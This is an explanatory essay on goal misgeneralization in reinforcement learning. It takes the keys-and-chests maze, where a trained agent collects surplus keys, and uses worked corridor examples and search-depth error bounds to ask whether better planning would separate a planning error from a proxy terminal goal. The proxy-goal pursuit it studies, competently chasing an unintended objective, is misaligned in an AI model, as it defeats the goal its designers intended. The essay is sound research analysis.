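# Would a Better Planner Stop Chasing the Wrong Subgoal? Keys, Chests and Two Explanations of a Trained Agent's Error

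## The keys-and-chests experiment and two explanations of it

The keys-and-chests experiment comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as possible. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in mazes where it was rewarded only for opening chests. Each chest used up one key, so the agent had to find keys first, and it learned to do this well. When the researchers moved it to mazes with more keys than chests, it kept gathering more keys than it could use.

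The agent may still be pursuing chests and wrongly judge that another key will help, or it may have come to pursue keys for their own sake. These explanations lead to different expectations about what would happen if the agent planned better. The question is whether anyone could use that difference to find out which explanation is true.

### The maze

Matthew Barnett proposed the game in 2019. He wanted to train an agent where keys are scarce and chests are common, then reverse the proportions. He expected the agent to learn the simple habit of collecting keys, since it would nearly always pass a chest on the way to the next key. To evaluate the agent, he suggested writing two others by hand, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that does the same for chests, and seeing which of them the trained agent resembles.

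Langosco and colleagues built the game, though they report no such comparison. They modified Heist, an arcade-like game from the Procgen suite. A program generates the levels, so an agent keeps meeting new layouts and gains little from memorising any one of them. In the modified version, an agent that touches a key adds it to its inventory, and an agent that touches a chest while holding a key opens the chest and loses the key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes, which the agent never saw during training, held twice as many keys as chests. As in most of the team's experiments, training ran over 100,000 generated levels and 200 million time steps.

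In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The game displays the keys the agent holds in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode (one play-through of one maze) trying to reach those, with chests still unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned the simple objective "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". They suggest this happened partly because key pickups are less sparse than chest openings, while the two still went together in training.

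The evidence for that description is fairly thin. The paper gives no rate for the excess collecting. It plots average reward, which is much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes, but the available reward may also differ because the mazes have different numbers of keys and chests. The team acknowledges that other objectives might explain its agents' behavior. It ran follow-up tests to distinguish between possible objectives for another game, CoinRun, but not for this one.

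Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) got firmer numbers when they later re-created the game in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They used a 13-by-13 grid, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual training maze and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test maze. An episode ended once the agent had opened as many chests as the keys allowed, or after 128 steps. The researchers mixed varying shares of key-rich mazes into the training and measured the average number of keys the agent carried, because an agent holding more than three keys in a maze with three chests has probably put too much effort into keys. Under the standard training method, which samples mazes from a fixed mixture, the agent kept over-collecting until key-rich mazes made up about a tenth of the mixture.

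As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, however, picking up several keys in one short detour can be the right move if it delays the next chest a little and brings the later ones forward by more. An agent therefore over-pursues keys only when it collects more than it can use to open chests and loses time or reward by doing so.

The pattern is not limited to keys. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a grid world where an apple gave +1, a collision with a monster gave −1, and a shield gave protection but no reward. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were present nearly the whole time. In 200-step test episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early. The agent trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes,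 which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step one.

A key in the maze, like a shield in the grid world, is an instrumental subgoal, something an agent pursues because it helps to reach something else. A terminal goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses the same terms for human goals.

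### Reward, value and search

We need names for the parts of an agent to discuss where an error might be. The reward function sets how much each event is worth when it happens. In the re-created maze, it gives +1 for opening a chest and 0 for everything else, including picking up a key. The policy, often a trained neural network, maps what the agent sees to what it does. For example, it might map a picture of the maze to a move left.

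Later reward counts for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number below 1 that multiplies reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0, as Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a handbook chapter, explains, an agent cares only about the next reward, and as γ approaches 1 it becomes more far-sighted. Both versions of the keys-and-chests game used 0.999. If an agent opens its chests at steps s₁, s₂ and so on, its return (the total of its discounted reward) is

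γ^(s₁−1) + γ^(s₂−1) + …

Suppose there are two chests and the agent opens them at steps 10 and 20. The return is 0.991 + 0.981, or 1.972. If the agent spends 30 steps collecting useless keys before opening the second chest, the return drops to 1.943, a loss of about 1.5 per cent. If it never opens the second chest because it is still trying to reach the inventory display when the episode ends, the return is 0.991, a loss of about half. So an agent that collects too many keys but still opens its chests loses very little return. That may be part of the reason why a small share of key-rich mazes in training did not eliminate the habit, although the game stops after 128 steps, so a long enough detour can keep the agent from opening a chest.

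The value estimate is the agent's learned guess of the total future reward from a situation. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe reward as what is desirable in the short term and value as what is desirable in the long term. Picking up a key earns no reward, but it should raise the value estimate as long as there is a chest for that key to open. If three chests are left and the agent already has three keys, a fourth key should not raise the estimate.

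A world model is what the agent uses to predict the results of its actions, for example that a step to the left runs into a wall, or that opening a chest costs a key. An agent with a world model can plan, which means comparing possible futures before it acts. Search depth is the number of steps ahead that a planner works out before it falls back on its value estimate. A planner with search depth d scores a sequence of d moves by adding up the discounted rewards r that it predicts along the way, and then adding the discounted value estimate V of the position where the sequence ends:

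score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(d−1)·r_d + γ^d·V

The planner makes the first move of the best sequence, then plans again from the new position. With four possible moves there are 4^d sequences of depth d, about a thousand at depth 5 and about a million at depth 10. A planner that tries them all has to stop early in all but the smallest mazes and rely on V to estimate the value of everything beyond that point.

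The keys-and-chests maze allows a shortcut that provides an exact standard of good planning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote a solver that ignores single steps and considers only the order in which the agent picks up keys and opens chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, or 10 keys and 3 chests, there are 21,600 such orders, and the solver tries every one. When there are three chests, its plans include three keys, and a fourth only if it lies on the way.

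### The two readings

The planning-error reading is that the agent wants chests and wrongly judges that more keys will help. The terminal-goal reading is that the agent has come to want keys for themselves. In both, saying that the agent "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it chooses its moves because it expects them to lead to that thing.

The two explanations make opposite predictions about stronger planning. If the agent's goal is to open chests, stronger planning should stop it from collecting too many keys, because a planner that looks far enough ahead will find that surplus keys open nothing. If its goal is to collect keys, stronger planning should help it find shorter routes to them and miss fewer, and it would put off opening chests.

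The second agent's proxy goal (the unintended goal that passes for the real one during training) is difficult to define for this game, according to Abdel Sadek and colleagues. They sketch a reward function for it that gives 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, with η between 0 and 1, but they never trained an agent on it. This function rewards picking up keys. An agent's goal might instead be to hold keys, in which case opening a chest would be a loss because it uses up a key.

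The usual terms tend to suggest the terminal-goal reading. In new conditions, an agent shows goal misgeneralization if it competently pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for, and capability misgeneralization if it loses its competence. An agent that got stuck against the walls of the test mazes would show capability misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues' agent kept finding its way to keys, so they class its error as goal misgeneralization, which they consider potentially the more dangerous kind of failure.

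But that classification rests on behaviour. Langosco and colleagues give a formal test of whether an agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some reward or more like the output of a fixed rule that reacts to what is in front of the agent. They computed it only for a simple grid world, and even a clear result would show that the agent pursues something, but not whether it pursues that thing as a means. Shah and colleagues state that their own definition requires no internal representation of a goal. It does require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions; otherwise, the failure counts as one of capability.

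The planning-error reading fits this scheme badly, because an agent that wants chests and moves through the maze without trouble but overrates a spare key is competent in one respect and incompetent in another. The same difficulty comes up for agents that set their own targets. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), evaluating a proposed target requires understanding whether and how the agent could reach it, and that understanding is itself a capability. An agent may therefore chase the wrong target because it evaluates targets badly. Calling the maze result goal misgeneralization doesn't settle which reading is correct.

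The inventory episodes also fit both explanations. An agent could mistake the inventory display in the corner of the screen for part of the maze whether it wanted the keys shown there to open chests or for their own sake.

### What "a better planner" could mean

Both predictions assume that the agent has a planner that somebody could improve. The agent of Langosco and colleagues had no separate planning component. It was a feedforward network that turned the current picture on the screen into a move, with no memory of earlier pictures and no search through possible futures. The network also had a critic, which learned to estimate value but did not choose the moves. The actor chose them, and in CoinRun the two turned out to favour different goals. A network might in principle learn to search internally. This would be mesa-optimization, in which a trained model runs an optimization process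 of its own, but Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate it.

So "better planner" must be defined before the predictions are clear. One option is to add a search around the trained network, with the critic's estimate as V. Another is to build an agent that plans from the start and vary its search depth, or give it a more accurate world model. A larger network trained for longer might also count, if there were a way to tell that it planned any better.

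How each of these changes would affect the surplus keys depends on where the error lies. If the value estimate rates one more key too highly, a deeper search replaces some of that estimate with predicted reward and may correct the error. If the world model is wrong, say because it predicts that a chest takes two keys, a deeper search works out the wrong future in more detail. In both cases the agent is after chests. The error could also lie in the reward the agent plans for. If that reward includes keys, a deeper search has no mistake to correct.

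There is some reason to take seriously the last possibility, that the network does not divide into such parts. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines another network that Langosco's team trained, with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Its task was to find cheese, which always lay in or near the top right corner of the maze during training. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and ignored it and went to the corner in others.

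## What each explanation predicts in one small maze

It is easier to follow an agent with separate parts than a trained network, because an error can be put into one part while the others stay correct. A corridor of seven cells is enough to work through both explanations:

`K  ·  A  ·  ·  ·  C`

The agent (A) has the last chest (C) four steps to its right and a key (K) two steps to its left. It already holds one key, so it can open the chest on arrival, and the key on the left is useless. At each step it moves left or right, and a move into the end wall leaves it where it is. Opening the chest gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

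The discount factor is 0.9, and a reward that arrives after t steps is worth 0.9^t. (The earlier formula used one fewer factor of 0.9 for each reward. This doesn't change the ranking of the routes, as long as the value estimate is rescaled too.) If the agent goes straight to the chest, it gets 0.9⁴ = 0.656. If it fetches the key first, it walks two steps left and six steps right, and gets 0.9⁸ = 0.430. The detour lowers the return by 0.226, about a third of the value of the direct route.

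An agent that plans perfectly and wants only chests goes right. The two agents below know exactly how the corridor works, but one has a bad value estimate and the other has a reward for keys.

### An agent that wants chests and overrates keys

The first agent counts the chest's reward correctly whenever its search reaches the chest. When the search stops short, the agent values the last position it reaches at 0.6 for each key it holds. This is a natural mistake for an agent trained where chests outnumber keys. A single key with a chest five steps away is worth 0.59, and in such mazes a second key would open a second chest. The estimate is wrong only because it also values the spare key at 0.6.

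At search depth 5, going to the chest scores 0.656. Fetching the key leaves the agent with two keys when the search ends, which scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.9⁵ = 0.709, so the agent goes left to the key. At depth 6, the two keys are counted one step later and score only 0.638, so the agent goes right to the chest.

| Search depth | Best score going right | Best score fetching the key | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
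| 2 | 0.486 | 0.972 | left |
| 3 | 0.437 | 0.875 | left |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.787 | left |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.709 | left |
| 6 | 0.656 | 0.638 | right |
| 7 | 0.656 | 0.574 | right |
| 8 | 0.656 | 0.517 | right |

At depths 2 and 3 the search does not reach the chest, so the score for going right counts only the one key the agent still holds. At depth 8 the search covers the whole detour, including the walk back to the chest, but the agent scores that plan at only 0.430. The 0.517 in the table is its score for fetching the key and then keeping both keys.

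In lecture slides on planning, Josiah Hanna of the University of Wisconsin–Madison writes that when a planner has a perfect model and an imperfect value estimate, deeper search generally leads to a better choice of action but takes more computation. This holds in the corridor, though the improvement comes all at once. Going from depth 2 to depth 5 more than doubles the computation without changing the first move. The search reaches the chest at depth 4, but it has to run two steps further before the discount shrinks the imaginary value of the second key enough to change that move.

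The detour also earns this agent less than 0.430, because that figure assumes it walks straight back. Once the depth-5 agent has picked up the key, the chest is six steps away, beyond its search depth. Every sequence of five moves leaves it with two keys and scores 0.709, so it has no reason to prefer one move over another. If it breaks ties at random, it may drift right. After one step, the chest is within its search depth again, but opening it scores 0.590, while keeping the keys still scores 0.709. The agent heads for the chest only once it is within three steps, where opening scores 0.729. If it breaks ties by always moving left, it stays against the wall for the rest of the episode and earns nothing.

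Searching to depth 6 prevents the detour, but an agent that had already made it would need depth 8 to come back. A depth-6 agent standing at the left end with two keys can only just reach the chest in its search. Opening the chest scores 0.531 and keeping the keys scores 0.638, so the agent stays.

A larger misjudgement needs a deeper search. If the agent values each key at v, it goes straight to the chest when

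2v × 0.9^d < 0.9⁴

where d is the search depth. At v = 0.7 this takes depth 8, at v = 0.8 depth 9, and at v = 1 depth 11. At v = 1, then, a planner of depth 10 can follow the entire detour to its end, knows that the second key opened nothing, and still goes left, because it can also imagine keeping both keys and never opening the chest. Its search multiplies the error in the estimate by 0.9^d, which gets small but does so slowly.

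How slowly deeper search corrects the error depends on the discount factor. With the 0.999 used in the real keys-and-chests games, and the estimate still at 0.6 per key, the agent would need a search depth of 187 to go straight to a chest four steps away. The game re-created by Abdel Sadek and colleagues ends after 128 steps, so a search of that depth would reach the end of every episode and never use the estimate. At any shorter depth, the discount would not yet have corrected the error.

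### An agent that wants keys

The second agent gets 1 for the chest and a bonus for each key it picks up, and the bonus is never subtracted later. The agent reaches the key after two steps, so a bonus of 0.5 has a discounted value of 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405. The chest at the end of the detour is worth 0.430, which brings the total to 0.835, compared with 0.656 for going straight to the chest. A planner that considers the whole episode therefore takes the detour. More search cannot change that choice, because it is correct under the agent's own reward.

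With a bonus of 0.2, the detour is worth only 0.162 + 0.430 = 0.592, so an agent that plans over the whole episode goes straight to the chest. It still values keys for themselves, but not enough to make this detour.

Less capable versions of the same agents behave differently. Suppose their value estimate is zero everywhere, so that they care only about rewards inside the search:

| Search depth | Going right | Fetching the key, bonus 0.5 | Fetching the key, bonus 0.2 |
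|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.162 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.162 |
| 8 or more | 0.656 | 0.835 | 0.592 |

The agent with the 0.2 bonus fetches the key at depths 2 and 3, when its search reaches only the key, and goes straight to the chest from depth 4 on. Better planning stops it from fetching the key unnecessarily, although its bonus for keys hasn't changed. The agent that overrates keys shows the same pattern, going left at shallow depths and right at deeper ones, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart from their moves alone.

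The agent with the 0.5 bonus fetches the key at depths 2 and 3, skips it at depths 4 to 7, and fetches it again from depth 8, where its search is deep enough to find a path to both the key and the chest. An experimenter who only raised the depth from 3 to 6 would conclude that the agent had wanted chests all along, while one who only raised it from 6 to 8 would see over-pursuit appear. The agent skips the key at depths 4 to 7 because it uses zero as its estimate of future reward. With an accurate estimate of its own future reward, it would fetch the key at every depth.

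Stronger planning makes a key-wanting agent better at getting keys in the corridor, as predicted, only if the planner sees far enough and the bonus for keys is large enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that a reward for keys makes it worthwhile to take "larger and larger detours". How large depends on η in the proxy goal they sketch, which gives a reward of η for a chest and 1 − η for a key. The detour in the corridor is worthwhile when η is below about 0.78, so a bonus of 0.5 (η = 2/3) is large enough but a bonus of 0.2 (η = 5/6) is not.

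If the spare key is one step to the left instead of two, the weaker key bonus affects the agent's choice again. The detour now takes six steps, and the agent with the 0.2 bonus gets 0.18 + 0.531 = 0.711 for it, more than the 0.656 for going straight, so it fetches the key. A perfect planner that values only chests compares 0.531 with 0.656 and still goes straight.

### When the predictions differ

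For a planner that sees the whole episode, the two explanations predict different moves when the detour costs something and costs less than the bonus is worth. If the chest is D steps away on one side and the key k steps away on the other, the condition is

0 < 0.9^D − 0.9^(D+2k) < 0.9^k × bonus

The middle term is what the agent loses by opening the chest 2k steps later. With the chest four steps away, the bonus has to exceed the following amounts:

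| Distance to the spare key | Smallest bonus that makes the detour worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.139 |
| 2 steps | 0.279 |
| 3 steps | 0.422 |
| 4 steps | 0.570 |

A 0.5 bonus therefore makes the agent go after keys up to three steps away, while a 0.2 bonus makes it go only after a key right next to it. If the planner is known to be good, an experimenter could roughly estimate the bonus by moving the key outward one step at a time until the agent stops going after it.

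For the agent that overrates keys, the estimate counts the keys the agent holds at the edge of the search, no matter when it picked them up, so at depth 5 a spare key scores 0.709 whether it is one step away or five. A key more than five steps away scores nothing because the agent cannot reach it within the search. This pattern comes from the particular error chosen here, and an estimate that was wrong in a different way could fade with distance, as the bonus does.

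Moving the chest further away reduces the reward lost by detouring for the key. With the chest 20 steps off and the key two steps off, a bonus of just 0.052 is enough to make the agent take the detour, so a long corridor can expose a much weaker preference for keys. But it also requires deeper search. The agent that values each key at 0.6 now needs a search depth of 22 before it goes straight to the chest, and at depth 10 it would look like an agent that wants keys.

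If the detour doesn't reduce the agent's return, neither taking it nor skipping it distinguishes the two explanations. Without a discount or a step penalty, the chest gives a reward of 1 whether the agent opens it after four steps or eight, so a perfect chest-seeker is indifferent to the spare key. It might fetch the key because of the order in which its program lists the moves. A small step penalty would restore the difference. At 0.01 per step, the four extra steps would reduce the return by 0.04, and an undiscounted agent would take the detour only for a bonus above that.

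The original game of Langosco and colleagues is close to the case where the detour has no penalty. With its discount factor of 0.999, the detour in the corridor lowers the discounted return by about 0.004, so a bonus of that size would offset it. Even a slight preference for keys could therefore send an agent left, but so could a tiny error in a chest-seeker's value estimate.

Layout can also let an agent collect a key without taking extra steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that all the keys in a maze may lie on a shortest path through the chests, in which case an agent that pursues only chests picks up every key anyway. They sort their mazes by the number of keys and chests and ignore the layout, so some of the mazes they count as distinguishing the two goals do not.

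*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested something like the free case with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that moved through small grids given to it as text. In one grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. An agent choosing between the routes at random would do so half the time, so the result suggests some pull towards the key. The evidence is weak, though, because a model can favour one of two equal routes for reasons unrelated to the key.

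In another grid, the researchers removed a locked door and left its key behind. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves went towards it. We would expect the drop from 67.3 to 17 per cent if the model were only weakly attracted to the key and usually ignored it when getting it took extra steps. But the grids differed in other ways, and the model found the goal far more often in the second (98.9 per cent of runs against 71.4), so the extra steps may not explain the drop. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, which would fit either explanation.

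The spare key must also be one the agent doesn't need. Suppose there is a second chest just beyond the first, the spare key lies one step to the left, and the episode ends only when both chests are open. If the agent goes right first, it opens one chest after 4 steps, has to walk back for the key, and opens the other after 15, for a total of 0.862. If it fetches the key first, it opens the chests after 6 and 7 steps, for a total of 1.010. A perfect chest-seeker would therefore also go left, making the same first move as an agent that seeks keys.

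## If the agent misjudges keys: what deeper search can and cannot correct

In the corridor, the agent that overrated its second key went straight to the chest once it searched six steps ahead. It had an exact world model, the true reward and a search that tried every sequence of moves, and a trained agent may lack any of these.

### How depth shrinks an error in the value estimate

As in the corridor, a planner of depth d scores each sequence of d moves by its predicted reward plus γ^d times the value estimate for the last position. It replans after every move.

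Suppose the rewards and the positions are right, so only the value estimate can be wrong. Let e be its largest error in any position, compared with the return from perfect play from there. Every score multiplies the estimate by γ^d, so no score is off by more than e·γ^d. In the worst case, a bad move scores too high by that amount and the best move too low by the same amount, so a single wrong move lowers the agent's return by at most 2·e·γ^d.

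The agent can make the same mistake at every later move, and a loss n moves later counts γ^n as much. Since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), the total loss is at most

2·e·γ^d / (1 − γ)

*How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) describes deep search in a way that leads to the same formula. A planner of depth d chooses the same moves as a planner that looks one move ahead but uses a better value estimate, made by updating the original estimate d − 1 times with the world model. Each update multiplies the largest error by γ or less. A planner that looks one move ahead loses at most 2·e·γ / (1 − γ), a known result that *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates as a lemma. Replacing e with e·γ^(d−1) gives the formula above.

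With an error of 0.5, the largest possible loss is:

| Search depth | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 999 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 990 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 980 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 951 |

These figures are very loose. In a maze with one chest the agent can't lose more than 1, and at γ = 0.9 the formula doesn't drop below 1 until depth 22. The corridor agent's largest error was 0.67, for standing at the left end with two keys. For that error, the formula guarantees a loss smaller than the one the detour causes only from depth 39, although the agent went straight to the chest from depth 6 onward.

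The formula is loose because it assumes the largest error, in the most harmful direction, at every move. Real errors partly cancel. If the estimate is 0.5 too high in every position, all the sequences gain the same amount and the agent chooses as well as before, unless some sequences end the episode. A sequence that opens the last chest has no future left to estimate, so its value isn't inflated, while a sequence that leaves the chest closed is still overestimated. An estimate that is too high everywhere can therefore make a planner put off opening the last chest, even if it doesn't overvalue keys in particular.

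Both versions of the keys-and-chests game use a discount of γ = 0.999, so searching to depth 50 reduces the possible loss by only about 5 per cent. Most of the benefit of search must then come from reaching the end of the episode, where the planner no longer needs the estimate.

There is good evidence that search corrects imperfect estimates in practice. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, combines a trained network, which suggests moves and estimates values, with a search through possible continuations. According to *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), AlphaZero plays much better with search than with its network alone because long lookahead corrects for the network's inevitable imperfections. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compares AlphaZero's value estimates with the true values of the legal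 positions in a game. Many of the estimates were wrong, and in one position the network picked a winning move while predicting a loss. AlphaZero still played optimally with search, but much worse when it chose moves from the network alone.

### When a short search does worse than none

The formula limits how far a planner can fall short of perfect play, but it doesn't guarantee that the planner will do better than the trained agent does without search. The error e is the largest error in any position, including positions the agent rarely met in training, and a search reaches many of those.

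Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) tested this on Atari games in *Improve Agents without Retraining*. They added an exhaustive search of a few steps to agents that had already trained on 50 million frames and reached superhuman scores. The search ran on an emulator of the games, so it used the exact future states and rewards. The only learned part was the value estimate at the end of each sequence of actions. Even so, the search lowered scores in many games, sometimes to the level of random play. The drop was worst at depth 1.

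In Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to return a ball. In one frame where the ball was dropping, the agent without search correctly moved left. A search of depth 1 compared the estimates for the four possible next positions and moved right. The agent had nearly always moved left in such situations, so its estimate for the position after that move was accurate, and it was low because the agent was about to lose. The agent had rarely seen the positions after the other moves and overestimated them.

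Hallak and colleagues explain the general problem with a simple statistical model. A search picks the highest of many noisy estimates, which tends to be one that is too high. Estimates are noisiest for moves the agent seldom made in training, so the search favours those moves. The agent with a depth-1 search chose the same action as the original agent in only 18 per cent of states in Breakout, and in 1.96 per cent in Frostbite, a game with 18 possible actions.

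This advantage for noisy moves grows roughly with the square root of the search depth d, because a deeper search compares more positions, but discounting multiplies it by γ^d. At γ = 0.9 the advantage starts to shrink after about five steps, and at γ = 0.999 after about 500. This calculation assumes that rewards inside the search don't help separate good moves from bad ones. In the Atari games they may have helped, since the damage was worst at depth 1.

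The researchers then subtracted a penalty from every sequence that began with a move other than the agent's own choice. They estimated the penalty from how much the value estimates changed between the current position and one step later. After this correction, scores rose steadily with search depth. At depth 4 they were more than double the original scores, and in BeamRider about five times as high. In Asteroids, the plain search worked as well as the corrected one.

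An agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys would rarely have held many spare keys, so its estimates for such positions are likely to be noisy. A short search could then make the agent collect more surplus keys, even if chests are its only goal and it has no consistent bias towards keys, but it could just as easily make the agent collect fewer.

Training with the search from the beginning avoids much of the problem, because the agent then learns from the positions its search leads to. Hallak and colleagues trained simple value-learning agents for two days each with searches of different depths. From depth 1 to depth 4, the score rose from 1,644 to 4,021 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 2,093 to 17,929 in Asteroids. They describe the improvement as steady, but Breakout scores fell from 581 at depth 2 to 420 at depth 3 before rising to 620, and Video Pinball scores were higher at depth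 3 than at depth 4. Because every agent had the same computing time, those with deeper searches took fewer training steps, so the comparison mixes the effect of depth with that of the amount of training.

### When the world model or the reward is wrong

A planner treats the predicted rewards along a sequence as correct. If the prediction for each step is off by up to α, the possible loss is 2α/(1 − γ), however deep the search. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.05 per step could lose as much reward as a chest gives. If the planner's reward function gives 0.05 for a key, the planner has a different aim rather than a mistaken estimate of how to get chests.

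An error in the world model gets worse with depth, because each prediction starts from the previously predicted position. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) proves a limit on the loss caused by errors in the model and the value estimate. It assumes that, for every move, the absolute differences between the predicted and real probabilities of each next state add up to at most α, and that the predicted reward is off by at most α. As depth increases, the part of the limit due to the model grows and the part due to the value estimate shrinks.

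As an illustration, take γ = 0.9, a value error of 0.5, α = 0.01, and rewards and values that each vary over a range of 1. Their formula then gives:

| Search depth | From the value estimate | From the model and reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 0.29 | 9.29 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 0.65 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 2.00 | 2.14 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

The best depth here is 10. The value-estimate figures are smaller than in the earlier table because this formula divides by 1 − γ^d, which suits a planner that makes all d moves before replanning. With a model ten times as accurate, the best depth would be greater.

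The formula is less useful for a maze, where each move has only one result. If the model predicts an open passage where there is a wall, the sum of the differences for that move is 2, the largest it can be. The formula then no longer guarantees anything, and whether a longer search helps depends on whether the wrong prediction lies on a route that matters. A model that leaves out a wall between the agent and a distant key would make the key look closer than it is.

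*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a similar formula with an added term for incomplete search, when the planner misses the best action sequence even under its own model. The discount does not shrink this term, and in practice the term may grow with depth because a deeper search is harder to complete.

In 2015, Jiang and colleagues studied how far ahead a planner should look when it must estimate its world model from data. *POMRL* (2022) restates their result. The planner may use a smaller discount factor γ than the one that measures its success, which gives less weight to distant rewards. The effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. When the planner has few observations of each move, the best horizon is short, because looking further ahead relies on too many poor predictions. The best horizon lengthens as the planner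 gets more data. In this setting, an agent may need to learn more about its world before it can benefit from looking further ahead.

The trade-off also shows up in control tasks where agents learn their own world models. *HaM-World* (2026) trained agents for 100,000 steps, froze the networks and varied only how many steps the planner looked ahead. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, only Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, still did better than at the default horizon. Returns on the other three fell by 8.8 to 85.8 per cent, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. These planners do well with short horizons partly because they replan after each move from what they actually observe, so their errors have only a few steps to build up.

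It's also hard to tell in advance whether a world model is good enough. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of a world model on a task called TwoRoom. The version with the least accurate next-step predictions was by far the best at long-range planning. In the most direct comparison, it succeeded in 23 episodes where the original developers' version failed, and failed in 2 where that version succeeded. One possible explanation is that the more accurate models pushed the planner towards extreme moves. But the versions also differed in how much past information they used, and three versions are too few to separate the explanations. The result may be specific to this task and planner. Still, it's a reason not to assume that a long search will correct the agent's mistakes just because the model's one-step predictions are good.

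### When the search follows the agent's own habits

Even with the right reward and an exact world model, a planner has to search far enough to find the chest. A search of every sequence soon becomes too expensive, so programs like AlphaZero use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The number of positions it may add before each move is its planning budget. On each pass, it goes down the tree by choosing the move with the highest score:

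score = Q + C·P·√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found so far after this move, and P is the probability the trained policy gives the move. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, and n is the number of times it has tried the move from there. The constant C sets how strongly the search favours moves with high P and low n.

Suppose the policy has learned to go after keys. It gives probability 0.95 to moving left, towards a spare key, and 0.05 to moving right, towards a chest four steps away. If both moves have the same Q, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to those probabilities, whatever the value of C. With a budget of 64, it goes right only two or three times. Each visit adds one position to the tree, so the search cannot reach the chest. Four visits to the right would need a budget of about 80, and all four would have to continue towards the chest.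 If the value estimate also favours keys, Q is higher on the left and the right side gets even fewer visits.

Finding the chest may not change the agent's move straight away either, because AlphaZero usually makes the move its search has visited most often. The average value on the right goes up and more visits go there, but the total on the right must first overtake the total already built up on the left.

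The search eventually tries every move, because the second part of a move's score keeps growing while the search neglects that move. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, agree that AlphaZero would make up for its network's errors with an arbitrarily large search budget, but they examined what happens with a limited one.

Their mazes were 8-by-8 grids. Two horizontal walls crossed each grid, and each wall had one opening at its left or right end. The agent started in the top left corner and earned a reward of 1 if it reached the bottom right corner within 100 steps, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor was 0.95. The agent trained with the openings in one arrangement, such as left then right, and the researchers then moved them. The search used the new layout, but the network's policy and value estimates still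 fitted the old one.

Standard AlphaZero did badly when the researchers swapped both openings, so that the best route was the reverse of the one it had learned. Its results barely improved even with a relatively large search budget. Dropping the policy from the score and exploring all moves evenly helped slightly in some of the other mazes. The search still relied on the old value estimates, and it spread its visits over so many moves that it couldn't look far ahead.

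The main problem was that the search kept looping. The changed maze had a wall where there had been an opening during training, and the network still gave the position in front of it a high value estimate. When the simulated agent bumped into the wall, it stayed where it was and got no penalty. Only the discount on each wasted step lowered the position's value, so the search needed a great many visits before it looked elsewhere.

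Tamassia and Böhmer changed the search in three ways. They set C to 0, so it went deep along the most promising route instead of exploring widely. They kept the useful part of the search tree from one move to the next, and they blocked loops by removing any move that led back to a position already on the same route. The resulting planner reached near-optimal performance in all the changed mazes, even with a small budget.

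Blocking loops mattered most. Without it, performance fell to almost zero at every budget tested. In one test, both versions searched a tree of 512 positions, starting from a cell in the maze with swapped openings. The version that allowed loops kept planning towards the right-hand corner and never looked beyond the wall, while the version that blocked them reached the goal several times and spent most of its budget there. The other two changes mattered less as the budget increased.

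These agents had the correct reward and a correct world model, and the reward never favored the wrong route. More search did not correct them until the researchers changed how the search worked. The mazes contained no keys, so the experiment did not directly test over-pursuit, but an agent whose goal is chests could get stuck in the same way.

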